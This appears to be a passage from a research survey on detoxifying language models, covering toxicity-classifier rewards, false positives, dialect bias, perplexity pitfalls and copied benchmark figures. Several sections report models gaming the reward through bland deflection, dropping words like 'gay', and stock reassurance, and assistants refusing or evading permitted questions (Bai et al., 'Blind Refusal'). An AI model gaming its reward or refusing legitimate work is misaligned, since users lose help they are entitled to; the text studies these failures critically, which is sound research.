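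The toxicity reward r(y) = 1 − t(y) depends only on the reply y. Suppose a chatbot says "That's a great question, and everyone's experience is different" both to a user who asks how to treat a burn and to one who asks why so many people left Hungary in 1956. Both replies get the same low toxicity score. A policy that only maximizes r therefore gains nothing by taking the prompt into account. A classifier that also takes the prompt as input can catch a reply such as "Exactly!" after an insult, but it still doesn't measure whether the reply answers a question.

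A toxicity score that ignores usefulness pushes a policy toward evasion only if an empty reply scores better than a helpful one. This is likely for several reasons.

Specific text has more chances to get a high toxicity score. Suppose each sentence of a frank reply about a divorce has an independent 3% chance of containing something that reduces the reward to zero. A ten-sentence reply would then keep its reward 74% of the time, while "I'm sorry to hear that" would keep it almost always.

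Readers also disagree about what is offensive, and Perspective's score is supposed to reflect how many of them would object. A remark that two readers in ten find disrespectful should earn a reward of 0.8, and a platitude that nobody minds should earn 1. Even a classifier that made no errors would therefore give the platitude the higher reward. Readers disagree about text that isn't rude, too. Welbl and colleagues print a news-like sentence about a motorbike that struck and killed a man, with a noise that people heard more than 1.5 km away. Of seven ratings, three were "not toxic", two "not sure" and two "toxic". Their raters were also unsure how to treat satire, neutral reports of war and crime, and toxic statements quoted in order to reject them.

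Finally, classifiers make errors that depend on the subject. Suppose 5% of the training comments are toxic and the word "gay" is ten times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. A classifier that knew only that a sentence contained this word should then give it a toxicity score of

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 0.34

The other words in "my gay brother runs a bakery" would lower the toxicity estimate, but the sentence would probably still get a lower reward than the same sentence with "tall" in place of "gay". A policy can get the higher reward by leaving out "gay", for example by writing about something else.

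### False positives after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues studied side effects like these in their 1.4-billion-parameter model. They tested three interventions, separately and in combination, none of which used reinforcement learning:

- Data filtering: they removed every training document with a Perspective score above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
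- Output filtering: the model writes up to four continuations and stops as soon as a separate toxicity classifier gives one a score below 0.01. If none qualifies, the program returns the one with the lowest score.
- PPLM, the guided decoding method that follows a classifier's gradient.

All three reduced the automatic toxicity measures on non-toxic prompts.

| Intervention | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
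|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Data filtering at 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Output filtering | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Data filtering at 0.05 and output filtering | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Welbl and colleagues tested whether readers noticed the improvement, using 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens from each variant. They deliberately included many with high Perspective scores and corrected for this in the averages. At least three people judged each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt. These readers also found the detoxified models less toxic, and their ranking of the variants was much the same as the ranking by Perspective score. The interventions had therefore removed a lot of text that really was toxic.

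The agreement was much weaker for the continuations that still scored above 0.75. Readers considered fewer of these continuations toxic as the intervention got stronger, and after strong detoxification most were false positives. In one of the filtered models, a description of a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95. Some of these comparisons are based on very little text, since the variant with all three interventions had only three samples in the highest range.

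The share of false positives can rise like this even if the classifier stays equally accurate. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic continuations and 1% of harmless ones. If 3% of a model's continuations are toxic, 71% of the flagged ones are toxic. If detoxification reduces the 3% to 0.2%, the 71% falls to 14%. So a policy at first raises its reward mainly by producing fewer toxic continuations, but later most of the remaining gain comes from avoiding harmless text that the classifier mistakes for toxic. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the automatic scores further would make the text less toxic to readers.

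Some of the remaining high scores were concentrated on particular subjects. In the model with the strictest data filtering, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% before filtering. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These shares rose because other kinds of high-scoring text had become rarer, not necessarily because the filtered model used these words more often.

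One of the researchers checked 50 of these continuations by hand and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. A policy trained to lower its scores further could remove almost a third of its high-scoring text by never writing "gay". If those 50 are representative, the policy would lose about as much harmless text as toxic text.

### Subjects that the filtered model covers less well

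The strictest data filtering made the model worse at predicting text, including text with low toxicity scores. Held-out loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52 on documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5, which was largely the filter's purpose, but it also rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on documents that scored below 0.1. Overall, the filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters.

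The filter more likely did harm by removing useful text along with the insults than by shrinking the corpus. Each training run used about 77 million text sequences, and 78 million documents remained after filtering, so training did not have to repeat the same documents many times. Accuracy at predicting a word that depends on a long passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others, including groups that the original model had not disadvantaged. Welbl and colleagues measured the loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The losses for female and male actors were almost identical before filtering (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. It also raised the loss more for sentences about marginalized ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The largest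 rise was for Hispanic Americans, although sentences about them had been the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict (a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans).

Dialect had a similar effect. Tweets in African-American English had an average Perspective score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African-American English less well (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

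When the filtered model continued tweets in each dialect, toxicity probability was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Readers saw no such difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the ratings.

This is good evidence that toxicity scores penalize some subjects and dialects, but only indirect evidence that models avoid topics. A higher loss on text about a group doesn't show that the model changes the subject when a prompt mentions that group. Raters found the filtered models' continuations nearly as consistent with their prompts as those of the unfiltered models.

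Data filtering may also understate the problem, because the model is never scored on its own text and so cannot learn that changing the subject improves its score. A policy trained on Perspective scores could learn this. However, Lu and colleagues trained Quark on such scores, and their raters found its text at least as topical as the base model's, so the incentive doesn't always have a visible effect.

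### Evasion in assistants trained to be harmless

Bland deflection is easier to spot in conversational assistants, because a user who asks a question can tell whether the reply answers it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes assistants that Anthropic built with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

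From these choices, a preference model learned to score replies so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues then used this score as the reward for PPO.

This reward is much broader than a toxicity score. A preference model learns from people's choices between whole replies, and the harmlessness task covered abusive language as well as help with crimes such as bank robbery. Its failures therefore don't directly show what would happen when optimizing against a toxicity classifier.

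Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many of the trained assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers think they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that", and to use this reply well it only has to recognize harmful requests. Helpful answers are much harder to learn. The scores fit this explanation, because the assistant's harmlessness score had reached the upper end of the range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness score was still well within the range.

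The data collection method contributed to the problem. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness task always continued with the worse reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore had no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the harm and try to change the user's mind. The models learned from this data what not to write, and they could avoid writing it by refusing.

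Bai and colleagues trained preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A score unrelated to helpfulness would pick the more helpful of two replies about half the time. The model trained only on harmlessness did far worse than that, so it usually scored the less helpful reply higher. One could test a toxicity classifier the same way, by scoring both replies in each helpfulness comparison and counting how often the less toxic one is also the more helpful.

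The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was weaker in larger preference models trained on both kinds of data. When harmlessness counted ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The reward seems to have influenced these assistants more than weak restraint did. Bai and colleagues report that changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness was enough to produce either extremely avoidant models or models that almost always engaged, although they describe this only from experience and give no counts. Weak restraint could also have contributed, since the KL coefficient was 0.001 and they say the penalty might have been unnecessary.

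The sample replies from Bai and colleagues' final assistant show how much avoidance varied by question. Asked "Who is the most beautiful person?", it replied that it had no opinion. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no personal opinion, then gave the legal position and a figure for public support. It answered a question about whether people with mental illness are "crazy" fully and directly. The researchers chose these questions to illustrate the range, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of reply was.

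### From refusals to stock reassurance

Later that year, much of the same team reported in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. It could also stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. The team attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages.

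For the new evaluations, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. With this instruction, the harmlessness rating of an assistant trained on the old human preferences fell in the later stages of training, but an automatic harmfulness score, calculated on a separate set of 64 prompts, kept improving. They suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive. If so, the two results diverged because the workers took evasion into account and the automatic score measured only harm.

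Their new assistant learned harmlessness from another language model, which compared pairs of replies using written principles. They describe the result as "virtually never evasive" and support this with sample replies from the old and new assistants. The paper's ratings come from 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. These comparisons record only which reply people preferred, so they don't show how often the models were evasive.

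With too much training, the assistant instead became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it called the idea false and harmful, said that all humans are equal, and then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". This reply answers the question clearly rather than deflecting it. The repeated reassurance resembles a small-scale distribution collapse, in which a phrase that earns a little extra reward after almost any provocative prompt ends up in most of the replies. Bai and colleagues say that principles discouraging overreaction seemed to help.

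### What carries over to toxicity scores

These assistants provide some support for the case against toxicity scores. If raters and preference models rewarded evasion even when they could see the question, a classifier that scores only the reply is unlikely to prevent it.

Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred a refusal to a harmful answer, so the preference model learned to score refusals higher, but a toxicity classifier is not trained on that preference. It may give a polite refusal 0.99 and a polite, useful answer 0.98, and with a moderate KL penalty a difference that small would hardly change the policy. A toxicity reward should therefore cause evasion mainly on subjects where useful answers score noticeably worse than refusals, such as religion, sexuality, crime and politics.

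*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts overly cautious replies as reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward without doing what people want. It attributes this behaviour partly to reward models that learn irrelevant features from the preference data. In *Constitutional AI*, by contrast, the raters themselves had rewarded evasion. A more accurate reward model would correct the errors caused by irrelevant features, but it would reproduce the raters' preference for evasion more faithfully. A toxicity reward can have either problem, since it can mistake a harmless word for an insult and can also correctly predict that some readers would object to a candid answer.

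*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses one minus a moderation classifier's score as part of the reward, and mixes in harmless prompts to keep the model from refusing everything.

### When a non-answer is the right answer

One objection is that refusing or changing the subject is sometimes the best response. An assistant shouldn't explain how to make anthrax, and a person who is insulted may do well to talk about something else. When a prompt stops halfway through a racist joke, any continuation that stays on the subject may be offensive. *Constitutional AI* concedes in a footnote that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts, although it aimed for an assistant that always engages and explains its refusals.

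Some of what looks like topic avoidance or bland deflection is appropriate, so this objection affects how we count failures. But it only weakly defends the reward, because "I can't answer that" gets the same score after a question about anthrax as after one about burns. A policy therefore can't learn from the score when to refuse.

Any measure of evasion must therefore exclude justified refusals. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) did this by varying whether a refusal was appropriate. The researchers used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and legitimate, so a good assistant should refuse. In the others, there was a strong reason to break the rule, for example because the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was indefensible, or someone had applied it retroactively. Automated checks removed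 cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, or where the method, such as forgery, gave the assistant a separate reason to refuse.

They sent the requests to 18 configurations of models current in spring 2026, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. A language model classified each reply as help, a hard refusal or a deflection, without being told which system had written it. It also noted whether the reply recognized the problem with the rule. The models refused 75.4% of the requests in which the rule did not deserve compliance. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help.

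These figures show that unhelpful caution was still common in 2026, at least for this unusual kind of request. They reveal little about its cause, since companies train such assistants with many rewards and instructions. Calling the caution unhelpful also assumes that an assistant ought to help people evade an unjust rule, which some readers and developers would reject. Pattison and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 32 models in which safety scores and needless refusals had a correlation of 0.89. This is consistent with caution spreading beyond the cases that call for it, but doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

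When someone expresses suicidal thoughts, whether a referral to professional help is evasive depends on what else the reply contains. *Constitutional AI*'s predecessor recommended therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure, but for someone in danger a referral may be the most useful part of the reply. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) therefore counts a referral as a deferral only when it replaces a substantive response, and places every reply in one of five categories. The table illustrates these categories with invented replies to a milder message, "I haven't slept properly since my brother died".

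| Category | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Nonresponsive | Autumn is a lovely time of year. |
| Explicit refusal | I can't discuss this. |
| Deferral | Please speak to a doctor or a counsellor. |
| Generic non-engagement | Grief is different for everyone. |
| Engaged | Bad sleep is common after a death. Is it harder to fall asleep or to stay asleep? If it goes on, a doctor can help. |

All five replies would probably earn a high reward for low toxicity. The "generic non-engagement" category is close to what the earlier sections call bland deflection, and the scheme detects it by whether a reply has substance.

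A safety classifier can't reliably detect needless refusals because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a needless refusal is safe text and the classifier is correct to label it "safe". The paper instead searches for typical refusal phrases in replies to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In a test on several versions of Google's Gemma models, the classifier usually found less needless refusal than the phrase search did in fine-tuned models. The phrase search also misses some evasive replies because its list of phrases is incomplete. It would catch "I can't discuss this" but not "Grief is different for everyone".

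## The case that the measurements mislead

In the tests on Gemma models, a safety classifier and a phrase search gave different estimates of how often the models refused needlessly. The measures of fluency, diversity and toxicity have similar weaknesses. People who blame the measurements accept that strong steering can ruin text, but they argue that the published figures exaggerate some failures, hide others, and often can't be compared between papers.

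### Perplexity after a toxic prompt

If a prompt breaks off halfway through an insult, the most probable continuation completes the insult. A method that avoids this produces a less probable continuation, so the text's perplexity rises even if the new ending is good English.

Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, use this argument to defend the high perplexity of their own method, ADLM. It freezes the smallest GPT-2 and adds one extra layer before the output. The layer receives a label, toxic or non-toxic. Kwak and colleagues trained it on labelled online comments, together with a small classifier that pushes the internal representations of the two kinds of text apart. To write a token, the program computes the logits under both labels and combines them:

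new logits = z⁺ + 4 × min(0, z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z⁺ comes from the non-toxic label and z⁻ from the toxic one. Tokens that score higher under the toxic label lose four times the difference, and all other tokens keep z⁺. The table gives the results for toxic prompts.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Rise over GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.88 | 59.13 | |
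| DExperts | 0.32 | 95.58 | 62% |
| ADLM | 0.12 | 159.66 | 170% |
| GeDi | 0.17 | 201.07 | 240% |

The paper says that ADLM's perplexity is 109% higher than that of DExperts, but ADLM's 159.66 is only 67% higher than DExperts' 95.58. The 109% comes from a row that also gives DExperts a rise of 53%, so it is probably ADLM's increase over GPT-2 on a subset of the texts.

By a rough calculation, only a small part of the rise in perplexity is unavoidable. Suppose only 1% of the base model's continuations of a prompt are harmless, and the harmless ones are as varied as the toxic ones. A typical harmless continuation is then 99 times less probable than a typical toxic one. Over 20 tokens, this multiplies perplexity by the twentieth root of 99, which is 1.26. ADLM multiplied it by 2.7, which would require texts about 400 million times less probable. Most of the prompts can't have been as extreme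 as the one supposed here. If all of them carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.88 would mean that only 8% of GPT-2's individual continuations were toxic.

So the argument is sound but explains only a small part of ADLM's perplexity. Style may account for some of the rest, since the extra layer learned from online comments. Kwak and colleagues attribute most of the increase to incoherent text that the model produces to avoid toxicity. But they also say the increase doesn't necessarily mean worse text, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

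Their better evidence is a study in which 45 people rated 20 continuations from each of three methods on a scale from 1 to 5. ADLM averaged 3.60 for grammar and 3.39 for fluency, both significantly higher than DExperts and GeDi. Its average of 3.00 for coherence did not differ significantly from theirs. People found ADLM more fluent than a method with much lower perplexity, so perplexity ranked those two methods wrongly for fluency. But the study did not include the original GPT-2, so it can't show that ADLM preserved GPT-2's fluency. Twenty texts per method is also a very small sample, and the texts followed a mixture of toxic and harmless prompts, whereas the perplexities in the table are for toxic prompts.

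Average perplexity can also mislead because a few texts may dominate it. In their sentiment experiment, Liu and colleagues used PPLM to steer GPT-2 Large toward positive text and measured an average perplexity of 142, compared with 29 for the base model. They traced the high average to occasional texts with extreme values. If 99 of 100 texts had a perplexity of 30 and the other had 11,000, the average would be about 140. A method that produces 99 good texts and one of gibberish would get the same score as a method whose texts are all mediocre. The median, or the share of texts above some perplexity limit, would distinguish the two methods.

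### What readers noticed

If perplexity exaggerates the damage, human readers should see less damage than perplexity suggests. Welbl and colleagues asked raters to judge comprehensibility, grammar and consistency with the prompt by answering yes, somewhat or no. The best possible average is 1.

| Intervention | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
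| Data filtering at 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Output filtering | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PPLM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Data filtering at 0.05 and output filtering | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The paper reports largest differences from the unmodified model of 1% for comprehensibility, 4% for grammar and 1% for consistency. In its table, the four-point difference is in consistency, not grammar, and is an improvement, from 0.92 to 0.96 with PPLM. The largest decline is three points, also in consistency, for the model with both kinds of filtering.

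These ratings are reassuring about data filtering and output filtering, neither of which pushes a model very hard toward a reward. They are less informative about PPLM, because Welbl and colleagues discarded its degenerate samples before the raters saw them. Their filter removed any text whose distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 scores averaged less than 0.5, so it would have removed the loop about a nice evening in the first section. The paper doesn't report how many texts the filter removed.

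The questions were also easy to pass. The unmodified model already scored 0.98 for grammar, so the scale left almost no room for improvement and probably doesn't register slight awkwardness. The five-point scale that Dathathri and colleagues used did show a clear drop in fluency for PPLM.

A high average for consistency can also hide abrupt changes of subject. One of the paper's prompts reads "But by the time it comes to that, the 99% will be". The unmodified model continued with "out. They'll be the losers", which got a Perspective toxicity score of 0.71. The model with the strictest data filter wrote "able to get the Apple Watch as well" and went on about Apple's software, for a score of 0.08. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how common such changes are, but it counts as a success by toxicity score.

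One measure in Kwak and colleagues' dialogue experiment rewards evasion even more directly. They applied ADLM to DialoGPT, a conversational model from 2020, and had it reply to Reddit threads, many of them offensive. Offensive replies fell from 64.2% to 6.8%. A second classifier judged whether each reply agreed with the thread, disagreed with it or took no position.

| Model | Offensive | Disagrees | Takes no position |
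|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 64.2% | 11.6% | 38.2% |
| DialoGPT with ADLM | 6.8% | 0.8% | 60.4% |

The paper treats a larger share of replies that take no position as better and a larger share that disagree as worse, so "people have different views on nurses" counts in the model's favour and "that's unfair to nurses" counts against it. The share of replies that agreed with an insult appears to have fallen from about 50% to 39%, which is an improvement. But replies that disagreed almost disappeared, and the scoring counts that as an improvement too.

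### How a subject can disappear without raising the loss

Held-out loss can fail to reveal topic avoidance. Welbl and colleagues prove that it may barely rise when a model almost stops writing about a subject.

Their proof concerns a filter that reads each finished text x and accepts it with probability c(x). If it rejects the text, the base model p₀ writes another one. The filtered model's distribution is

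p(x) = p₀(x) c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Suppose every text has at least a probability ε of being accepted. Since Z can't be greater than 1, p(x) is at least ε p₀(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

loss after filtering ≤ loss before filtering + (−log ε)/n

If ε is 0.01 and texts are 100 tokens long, the loss can rise by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046 per token. This would raise a model's perplexity from 11 to at most 11.5.

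The filter must accept every text with a probability of at least ε. An average acceptance rate of ε is not enough, because a filter that accepts 99% of all texts but never one about elections would give election texts a probability of zero and an infinite loss. The bound does apply to a filter that accepts election texts very rarely.

Suppose 5% of the base model's texts are about elections, and the filter accepts 1% of these and every text on other subjects. Election texts then make up 0.05% of the output. Held-out loss rises by 0.046 per token on texts about elections and by about 0.002 on a representative mixture of subjects. A table with two decimal places might not show the increase on the mixture.

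The increase is small because the filter's rejection lowers the probability of a text only once, however long it is. Once a text is clearly about an election, the filtered model predicts the rest of it as well as before. Almost all of the increase falls on the few words that introduce the subject, so researchers could look for it there instead of averaging over all 100 tokens.

Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on the increase in loss for Wikipedia sentences about several groups. For a filter that keeps the least toxic of four continuations, the limits ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 per token and were very similar for female and male actors. They warn that this does not prove the filter is fair, because the loss would also rise very little with a classifier that flagged every mention of a female actor. A small difference in loss between groups is therefore not evidence that a filter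 is unbiased, though a large one is evidence of bias.

The bound also helps explain the larger loss after data filtering. For documents with low toxicity scores, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 per token. An output filter could raise the loss that much on a 100-token text only if it accepted about one such text in 24 million. So the model trained on filtered data had probably also become worse at predicting ordinary words, not just stopped writing about some subjects.

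### Twenty-five copies of one sentence

Less varied output can improve the toxicity measures without making any single text less toxic, because 25 different texts are more likely to include a toxic one than 25 copies of the same text.

Suppose 3% of a model's continuations are toxic, and different continuations of the same prompt are independent. The table shows what happens if the 25 samples contain fewer different texts.

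| Different texts among the 25 samples | Prompts with at least one toxic sample |
|---|---|
| 25 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 1 | 3% |

In every row, someone who reads one sample still has a 3% chance of seeing a toxic text. If toxic texts score 0.8 and all others score 0.1, expected maximum toxicity likewise falls from 0.47 with 25 different texts to 0.12 with 25 copies of one text.

The toxicity probability can also be high when few samples are toxic. With 25 samples per prompt, if 3% of all samples are toxic and no prompt has more than one, 75% of prompts have a toxic sample. We can therefore infer little from the toxicity probability about how often a user would see toxic text. Papers could easily also report the share of individual samples that are toxic.

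This effect is too small to explain the best results on GPT-2. Lu and colleagues' Quark lowered distinct-2 from 0.85 to 0.80, or about 6%. If that made the 25 samples equivalent to 23.5 different texts, toxicity probability in the example would fall from 53% to 51%, whereas Quark reduced it from 52% to 3.5%. The estimate is rough, because near-copies with a few changed words lower distinct-2 less than exact copies do, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Complete collapse would also be obvious, since 25 copies of a 20-word sentence have a distinct-2 of about 0.04. The calculation matters more for methods that cut diversity sharply and for papers that don't report diversity.

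### Figures copied from one paper to another

Rerunning every older method takes a lot of compute, so many papers copy results from earlier tables. Copied results are comparable with new ones only if the measurements have stayed the same, but the measurements of perplexity and toxicity have changed.

The perplexities that Lu and colleagues copied from Liu and colleagues come from a set-up in which GPT-2 Large scored 25.45, not 11.31, and neither paper explains the difference. Lu and colleagues also list a perplexity of 25.83 for DExperts when steering toward positive text in the sentiment experiment, where Liu and colleagues give 45.83. This may be a typing error or come from a different version of the paper.

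The problem continues in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its guided decoding method, LTLA, adds to GPT-2 Large a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model that can sum over all possible continuations exactly. Before each token, LTLA uses the hidden Markov model to estimate how toxic the rest of the text is likely to become after each candidate, and adjusts the candidates' probabilities accordingly.

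Their table lists GPT-2 Large, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 and a perplexity of 25.57, next to older results for other methods. PPLM had lowered expected maximum toxicity slightly, from 0.527 to 0.520, in the experiment that produced this figure, but next to 0.385 it appears to have made the model much more toxic. Quark had raised perplexity in its own experiment, but the table gives it a perplexity of 12.47, less than half that of the base model.

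The next table compares each method with the base model as measured in the same paper. The base model's perplexity shows which paper each comparison comes from: 25.45 for Liu and colleagues, 11.31 for Lu and colleagues, and 25.57 for Yidou-Weng and colleagues.

| Method | Perplexity, base model to method | Rise | Expected maximum toxicity, base model to method | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 25.45 to 32.58 | 28% | 0.527 to 0.520 | 1% |
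| Fine-tuning on non-toxic documents | 25.45 to 31.21 | 23% | 0.527 to 0.428 | 19% |
| GeDi | 25.45 to 60.03 | 136% | 0.527 to 0.363 | 31% |
| DExperts | 25.45 to 32.41 | 27% | 0.527 to 0.314 | 40% |
| PPO | 11.31 to 14.27 | 26% | 0.527 to 0.218 | 59% |
| Quark | 11.31 to 12.47 | 10% | 0.527 to 0.196 | 63% |
| Hidden Markov model without GPT-2's internal state | 25.57 to 29.83 | 17% | 0.385 to 0.163 | 58% |
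| LTLA | 25.57 to 29.81 | 17% | 0.385 to 0.152 | 61% |

In absolute terms, LTLA looks clearly less toxic than Quark but has more than twice the perplexity. Relative to their base models, the two reduce toxicity by almost the same proportion and differ fairly little in fluency.

Percentages don't fully solve the problem. A 10% rise from 11.31 may not sound the same to a reader as a 10% rise from 25.57. The methods also reach different levels of toxicity, so a fair test would compare their fluency at equal toxicity. The toxicity column is also weaker for PPO and Quark, because Lu and colleagues scored these two between January and May 2022 but their figure for the base model comes from the 2021 paper. On the story prompts, where both the base model and Quark seem to have been newly scored, Quark still cut expected maximum toxicity by 66%, so the older score doesn't fully explain the large reduction.

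Copied figures can also lead researchers to misdiagnose a failure. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest that some older methods with very low perplexity, sometimes below the base model's, have collapsed into safe, repetitive text. They mark two scores as suspicious: 12.97 for FUDGE, a guided decoding method, and 21.59 for DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Both methods also have reduced diversity, which is a better reason for suspicion. But a perplexity of 12.97 is low only if the base model scored about 25 in the same set-up, and in Lu and colleagues' set-up it would be higher than the base model's.

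Yidou-Weng and colleagues use three names for the same toxicity measure. They report in their introduction that LTLA reduced average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015, but they call the same numbers maximum toxicity in the results section and a probability in the appendix's full table. "Probability" is almost certainly right, since the base model's 0.254 closely matches the toxicity probability of 0.257 that Deng and Raffel measured for GPT-2 Large in 2023.

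Several details of the set-up, including text length and the method of averaging, could produce perplexities as different as 11 and 25 for the same model. Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured 25.57 for GPT-2 Large on short continuations and 13.74 on continuations of 1,000 tokens, probably because the scoring model predicts words better when it can see more of the text. Two texts with perplexities of 5 and 45 have an average perplexity of 25, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 15. Papers rarely describe the averaging method.

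### A toxicity score that changes without notice

GPT-2 Large's parameters have not changed since 2019, so its expected maximum toxicity probably fell from 0.527 to 0.385 because Jigsaw has retrained the model behind Perspective. Jigsaw did not give the new model a version number that researchers could cite or request, so anyone who sends a text to the service gets a score from whatever model is running that day. Yidou-Weng and colleagues don't discuss the lower figure, but it is almost identical to the 0.384 that Deng and Raffel got from the 2023 version of Perspective.

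This change is larger than the effect of some detoxification methods. The toxicity probability of unmodified GPT-2 Large fell from 0.520 to 0.254, while fine-tuning the same model on non-toxic documents had lowered it only to 0.360, as scored in 2021. A researcher who scored a detoxified model in 2023 and compared it with a base score from 2021 would have seen toxicity fall by about half even if the detoxification had no effect.

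Lu and colleagues give the dates of their queries in a footnote, which is good practice but only helps readers who know when the classifier changed. It is safer to rescore all methods' texts on the same day, which requires researchers to publish their generated texts as well as their average scores.

The scores also depend on where a text ends. Most experiments stop after 20 tokens, which can cut a word in half, and Welbl and colleagues point out that the remaining piece may look like a swear word. They repeated their tests with continuations of up to 100 tokens, cut at the end of the last complete sentence. With non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.17 to 0.04 for the model with the strictest data filter, but only from 0.44 to 0.37 for the unmodified model. Longer texts should give more opportunities for toxic language, so the original cut-off may have caused many of the filtered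 model's high scores.

Perspective was also designed for comments in online discussions, not for fragments of machine-written web pages. In Welbl and colleagues' data, it agreed least with human raters on the texts that mattered most for further detoxification. Among the filtered model's continuations of non-toxic prompts that scored above 0.75, higher Perspective scores went with lower human toxicity ratings (rank correlation −0.33). There were few such texts, so the negative sign may be due to chance, but these data provide no evidence that lowering such scores would make the text less offensive.

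### Measuring toxicity after Perspective

After Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to use it to score new text or rescore old text to check a result. A public archive will preserve Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to study the classifier's errors or train an imitation of it, but the imitation would probably also give high scores to harmless sentences containing the word "gay".

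Researchers can store a copy of an open classifier, and that copy will give the same scores in ten years. An open classifier can also be at least as accurate. For their output filter, Welbl and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a small open language model from Google, on public comments that people had rated for toxicity. They then compared both classifiers with human judgements of text from eight model variants, and the BERT classifier had the higher rank correlation for seven of them.

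| Intervention | BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Data filtering at 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Output filtering | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Data filtering at 0.05 and output filtering | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers used Perspective scores to choose which texts the raters saw, and Perspective has changed since 2021. But the differences are large enough to suggest that Perspective became popular more because it was convenient than because it was unusually accurate.

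Using the same classifier to train a model and to grade it hides the classifier's mistakes. If a policy learns to avoid a harmless word that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic, its grade improves. Grading with a second classifier makes such mistakes less likely to stay hidden. For example, when Saglam and Kalogerias rescored TIDE's output with Detoxify, its lead over RAD almost vanished on two of four models. Two classifiers trained on similar comments may still share many errors, so some human ratings remain necessary.

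A new toxicity classifier would not measure fluency either. *CausalDetox* (April 2026) rates fluency separately from toxicity, which makes it possible to spot harmless gibberish, though a platitude would still pass both tests.

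## Does the KL penalty preserve fluency and diversity?

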